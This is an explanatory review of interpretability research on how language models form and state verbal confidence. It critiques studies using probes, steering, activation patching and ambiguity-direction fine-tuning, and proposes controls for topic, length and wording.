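A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which the layer updates using information from earlier tokens. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, trained to predict something such as the confidence the model is about to state. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Two interventions test whether the model uses it. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations. Patching replaces a token's activations with those from another run.

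### Confidence forms just after the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model evaluates its answer only when asked for a confidence rating, or evaluates it earlier and retrieves the result when asked. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers, on trivia questions. Each prompt contained, in order, a question, Gemma's earlier answer, a line break, instructions to pick one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the text "Confidence:".

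Gemma reads from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the instructions that follow. If those activations already control the stated confidence, Gemma must have evaluated the answer before it read those instructions. However, the prompt opened by telling Gemma it would see an answer it had given before, which might itself have led it to evaluate the answer.

Kumaran and colleagues computed a steering direction by averaging the activations from 25 trials rated "Almost certain" and subtracting the average from 25 rated "No chance". They used only trials with correct answers, so the direction doesn't simply separate right from wrong. Adding it at the line break raised stated confidence and subtracting it lowered confidence, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25. The effect at the final colon peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering the token right after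 the line break or the token just before the answer had no effect.

For patching, they took 200 high-confidence trials and replaced the input for each answer token with an average from other trials, so that Gemma no longer had access to its answer. Its stated confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in layer 25 alone, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, whereas restoring those at the next token recovered none. We would expect a partial recovery, because the damaged answer still affected every other token and layer.

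The swap experiment gives stronger evidence that the line break carries information about confidence. Kumaran and colleagues copied the activations at the line break from one trial into another. Confident trials became less confident when they received activations from unconfident ones, and the reverse swap raised confidence. Swaps between trials with similar confidence showed how much disruption to expect from any foreign activations. Length can't explain much of the transfer, because the donor and recipient questions differed by less than three tokens on average, and the answers by about half a token.

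Attention lets a token take information from earlier tokens. A last experiment blocked it between chosen tokens to trace how the confidence signal reaches the rating. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking it to an irrelevant token. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21%, with the peak in layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, with an earlier peak in layers 22 to 28. The information seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

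The information can also take other routes. With the longer original prompt, blocking the direct link from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because the more than one hundred instruction tokens between them could relay the information. Blocking all later tokens from attending to the answer's last token changed half the ratings. When only the line break could attend to it, 20% still changed.

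Kumaran and colleagues found similar results for Qwen2.5-7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small. In Magistral, however, erasing the information at the line break had no more effect than erasing it at the next token, apparently because the written reasoning contained the same information.

### More than the probability of the answer

A simple explanation of stated confidence is that the model reports how probable its answer was. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues calculated six summaries of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last token. Together, these explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the activations at the line break, in layer 40, explained another 38%:

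$$R^2_{\text{activations, unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{probabilities}} = 0.48 - 0.10 = 0.38$$

The 38% figure probably underestimates what the activations contain. In another analysis with a differently tuned probe, activations at the line break explained about 75% of the variance by themselves.

These results are evidence that stated confidence is not just a readout of the answer's probability. The failure to steer confidence from the token before the answer also supports this, because the activations at that token determine the probabilities for the answer's first token.

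However, the six summaries cover only the tokens that Gemma wrote. Suppose it gives "JFK" and "Kennedy" a probability of 0.5 each. Whichever it writes scores 0.5, even though all the probability is on the same person. An answer also scores 0.5 if the probability is split evenly between two different presidents. A model that added up the probabilities of equivalent answers would state higher confidence in the Kennedy case, but in this regression the difference would appear to come from something other than probability.

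Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But stated confidence did not predict correctness better than the mean log-probability of the answer did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). The 38% is variance in Gemma's stated confidence, and some of it may be unrelated to whether the answer was right.

### The missing comparison with the text

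Kumaran and colleagues did not include topic, wording or length in this regression. The swaps controlled for length but not for topic. If Gemma is usually confident about films and unsure about chemistry, many of its low-confidence trials will be chemistry questions. The activations at the line break might then encode only that the question was about chemistry, and copying them would still lower confidence. The steering direction has the same weakness, because the 25 confident and 25 unconfident trials used different questions.

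Features of the question alone don't seem enough to explain the model's stated confidence. The token just before the answer comes after the whole question, so its activations can reflect the question's topic and length. But a probe on those activations explained only about 20% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 75% for a probe at the line break after the answer. Much of the signal therefore seems to depend on the answer, possibly on surface features such as its length, the rarity of its words, or whether it is a name or a date.

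The missing analysis would add a text-only baseline to the six probability summaries. Suppose the summaries alone explained 10% of the variance, adding the length of the question and answer and an encoder's prediction from their text raised this to 35%, and then adding the activations raised it to 48%. The activations would uniquely explain 13% of the variance, not 38%. The analysis would again need to test the predictor on unfamiliar topics.

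A more direct test would be to swap the signal at the line break between two trials on the same topic. The text-only predictor should give both trials the same confidence, but Gemma should have stated different levels. If the recipient's confidence still moved towards the donor's, the line break would contain information that the predictor doesn't capture. That information could be an estimate of the model's own chance of error rather than a measure of ambiguity, and these experiments included no human judgments of ambiguity or difficulty to check it against.

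### Confidence and the decision to abstain

A related study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), did include features of the question. The researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options, then the same questions with a fifth option to abstain, which it chose 57% of the time. They predicted these decisions from its confidence in the first round, the difficulty of the question, the availability of relevant information in outside sources, and ten numbers that summarised the question's meaning.

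Token-probability confidence was by far the best predictor of abstention, with a standardised effect about ten times as large as any other. By itself it had a pseudo-R² (a rough equivalent of explained variance for yes-or-no outcomes) of 0.106, compared with 0.019 for difficulty and 0.017 for the ten text measures together. This suggests that confidence reflects more than the question's topic, since otherwise the text measures should have predicted abstention nearly as well. However, those ten measures are a coarse summary of the question and didn't cover the answer options.

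Kumaran and colleagues report similar findings for stated confidence. In all four models they analysed, it predicted abstention independently of token-probability confidence, though it was worse than token-probability confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The stated number therefore contains information about the model's later behaviour that the answer's probability lacks. This doesn't show that the number tracks ambiguity, since an unfamiliar phrase could both lower stated confidence and make the model more likely to abstain.

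The control for difficulty was GPT-4o's own accuracy over 20 runs with the options in different orders, so it accounts for how hard the questions are for that model but not for how hard they are for people.

Gemma 3 27B abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. A mediation analysis attributed about two-thirds of the effect of steering to a shift in confidence. But the measure of that shift included the fall in the probability of the "abstain" option, and Gemma always chose its most probable option, so the measure of the supposed cause was partly a measure of the outcome. This part of the study also measured confidence from token probabilities, so it is weak evidence about how stated confidence works.

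### What the model encodes about human difficulty

Stated confidence could follow human disagreement because the model has learned which kinds of problem people find hard. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) used probes to look for this information in 60 open models in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*. The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty ratings based on students' results on mathematics competition problems. The best correlation was 0.58 for grade-school problems rated by how often other language models solved them.

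They conclude that models encode human ratings of difficulty better than ratings derived from models. But the two kinds of rating came from different sets of problems, and competition problems may be easier to rank. The model-derived ratings also measured difficulty for other models, and there is little reason to expect the probed model to represent those models' weaknesses.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, removed both problems by using the same competition problems for both measures and testing how often each model solved them itself. They also compared the probes with two text-only baselines, the kind of check missing from the work on Gemma. One used only the number of words in the prompt. The other used word counts, giving more weight to words that appear in few problems. The table gives the range of rank correlations over two Qwen2.5-Math models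 and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning:

| Predictor | Human difficulty | Model's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.40 to 0.64 |
| Weighted word counts | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.47 |
| Length | 0.15 | 0.19 to 0.30 |

Human difficulty was again easier to predict from the activations, with the probe reaching a correlation of 0.87. But vocabulary alone predicted it with a correlation above 0.7, so much of the probe's result could come from the words in the problem. Length mattered little. Without the vocabulary comparison, readers could easily conclude that the model had judged how hard the reasoning would be for a student.

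Part of the gap between human and model difficulty may come from noisier model labels. GPT-OSS-20B attempted each problem only five times, so its measured success rate could take only six values, while the students' ratings came from large numbers of test-takers. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the Qwen models, which made 50 attempts per problem and still had correlations of only 0.64.

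As GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, it solved more problems, and the correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40. The correlation for human difficulty hardly changed. Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret this as a growing gap between what is hard for people and what is hard for the model. When a model solves nearly every problem, its success rate also varies less from problem to problem, which would lower the correlation even if its activations were equally informative.

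Neither study asked the models for their confidence, but both show that models contain information about human difficulty. Stated confidence could therefore draw on that information, even on problems the model solves easily. One test would be to steer a model along the direction for human difficulty and then ask how confident it is. Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along this direction and found that moving it towards "easy" made its answers shorter and more often correct, but they didn't measure its confidence.

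### Stated confidence and accuracy

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found that the directions in a model's activations that predict its accuracy and its stated confidence were almost unrelated. If stated confidence closely tracked the model's chance of error, the activations that predict one should largely predict the other. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance and the confidence probe up to 85%.

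They compared the two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weights. A cosine of 1 means the weights point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The cosine was below 0.04 in every layer.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because perpendicular probes can still make the same predictions. For example, two activations might always rise and fall together. If the accuracy probe reads only the first, with weights (1, 0), and the confidence probe reads only the second, with weights (0, 1), their cosine is 0 but their predictions always match. Two arbitrary directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also usually nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions and found them about as far apart as random sets, but the correlation between the probes' predictions for the same questions is a more direct measure of whether they contain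 the same information.

Their calibration results are better evidence of a gap. They used the accuracy probe to estimate the right confidence for each question in MATH, a set of competition problems, and steered the model towards that number. Calibration error fell from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral-7B and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. The models' activations therefore contained information about accuracy that their stated confidence did not reflect. Since the probe reads the prompt before the model answers, that information could include the topic or type of problem.

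Miao and Ungar also built their steering direction more carefully. They used 11 prompts for each question, most of which encouraged a particular level of confidence, and subtracted the activations for low confidence ratings from those for high ratings of the same question. This kept the question's topic, difficulty and wording the same in each comparison. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along this direction moved its average stated confidence on MATH from 18% to 86%. Directions built from MATH also worked on general knowledge and trivia questions, though the effect was much smaller for Qwen.

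So a model's stated confidence can change greatly while the question stays the same. But the direction came from prompts that encouraged different levels of confidence, so it may represent how confident the model has been told to sound. This result doesn't show why confidence differs between questions under a single prompt.

Miao and Ungar also claim that solving a problem interferes with judging confidence, an effect they call "reasoning contamination". They computed the difference in average activations between high and low confidence, and the difference between high and low accuracy. The cosine between these two differences reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 when it also solved the problem. But the combined prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the change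 must come from the wording of the request or from preparation for the task.

### Directions for ambiguity

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, tried to find ambiguity itself in the model's activations. They used AmbiEnt, a dataset of ambiguous sentences with rewrites that settle the meaning. For example, "John and Anna are married" could mean that they are married to each other or to other people, and adding "to each other" makes it clear. They used 907 pairs of sentences and rewrites to build directions representing ambiguity, and 226 to choose among the model's layers.

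The researchers put each sentence into a prompt that asked whether it was ambiguous, and recorded the model's activations near the end of the prompt. The ambiguity direction is the average difference in activations between the ambiguous and clear versions of the sentences. They calculated a separate direction for each of four kinds of ambiguity: word meaning, sentence structure, context, and the scope of words such as "not" and "many".

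A direction that simply pushed the model to say "Yes" would make every sentence seem ambiguous. To check for this, Nikas and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred "Yes" to "No" for each sentence $s$:

$$\psi(s)=\log P(\text{Yes}\mid s)-\log P(\text{No}\mid s)$$

They steered the model towards ambiguity and then away from it, and took the difference $\Delta$ between the two scores. Selectivity is the average difference for ambiguous sentences minus the average for clear ones:

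$$\mathrm{Sel}=\overline{\Delta}_{\text{ambiguous}}-\overline{\Delta}_{\text{clear}}$$

Selectivity is how much more steering moves the score on ambiguous sentences than on clear ones. If it moves the score by 0.6 on ambiguous sentences and by 0.4 on clear ones, selectivity is 0.2. If steering pushed the model towards "Yes" equally on both, selectivity would be zero. Selectivity was highest in the lower-middle layers, but Nikas and colleagues describe the steering effect as weak.

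They don't report matching the pairs for length, and their published examples differ in length. "John and Anna are married" has five words, while its clear versions have six and eight. "The novel has not been banned in many schools" has nine, while its clear versions have 11 and 14. Averaging over many pairs won't remove this difference if the clear version is usually longer, so the ambiguity direction may partly track how short a sentence is. Selectivity doesn't rule this out, because the ambiguous and clear sentences used to measure it differ in the same way. Length-matched pairs would avoid the problem.

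Asked when the current Dalai Lama was born, one model gave the right year and a stated confidence of 5 out of 5. When steered towards ambiguity, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 4. Its explanation was that the title might also refer to a successor, whom the model had made up. The direction made the model describe a clear question as ambiguous, which is different from making it better at detecting real ambiguity.

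### Fine-tuning along the ambiguity directions

Steering improved calibration only occasionally and did not consistently beat random directions. Nikas and colleagues therefore used the four directions in fine-tuning, in a method they call DART. The model trains on questions with known answers, and a penalty discourages changes to its activations unless they lie along the ambiguity directions. For each question, the loss is

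$$\mathcal L=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,\bigl\|(I-P)(h-h_0)\bigr\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{answer}}$ is the usual penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, and $h-h_0$ is the change in the activations since training began. Multiplying by $I-P$ removes the part of the change along the ambiguity directions, so only the rest is penalised. The weight $\lambda$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so the penalty on the change dominates for questions the model already answers well, while for other questions it mostly learns the answer.

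For Llama-3.3-70B, the results on AmbigQA's factual questions were:

| Method | Calibration error | Usefulness for deciding when to trust an answer | Answer quality (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

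Ordinary fine-tuning produced 92% of DART's reduction in calibration error. The ambiguity directions reduced the error a little further and did better than random directions. However, they made almost no difference to how useful the confidence was for decisions, and the answers were slightly worse than after ordinary fine-tuning.

The comparison with random directions shows that the choice of directions matters, but not that ambiguity is the reason. A random direction usually corresponds to nothing in particular, so directions built from pairs that differ in length, difficulty or topic would be a harder test, and might improve calibration just as much. Nikas and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated ambiguity from difficulty or from uncertainty in general. They found that a sentiment direction had little effect, but they tested it only with steering, which had little effect in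 general.

These main results also use token-probability confidence. Stated confidence was much worse calibrated and usually improved less. For Llama-3.3-70B on multiple-choice questions, steering barely changed the quality of stated confidence, and DART made it more useful for decisions on MMLU but not on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

A model can also become better calibrated without lowering its confidence on ambiguous questions. Nikas and colleagues trained the models on the accepted answers for each reading of an AmbigQA question and scored them against those answers. A model could therefore answer an ambiguous question correctly by choosing any reasonable reading, and high confidence would be appropriate. To learn whether DART makes confidence track ambiguity, one would have to compare the trained model's confidence on clear and ambiguous versions of the same question.

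Patching could test whether ambiguity itself contributes to stated confidence. A researcher would have the model grade two versions of a student's reply that differ in one word, such as "A is larger" and "it is larger". The researcher would then copy the activations just after the grade from the ambiguous version into the clear one, before the model states its confidence. If the grade is the same but confidence falls, the copied activations must contain something from that one word that lowers confidence. Repeating the test with activations from a clear paraphrase of the same length would show how much of the fall any change of wording produces. With enough human ratings of each reply, the researcher could also see whether confidence falls further on the replies that raters disagree about most.
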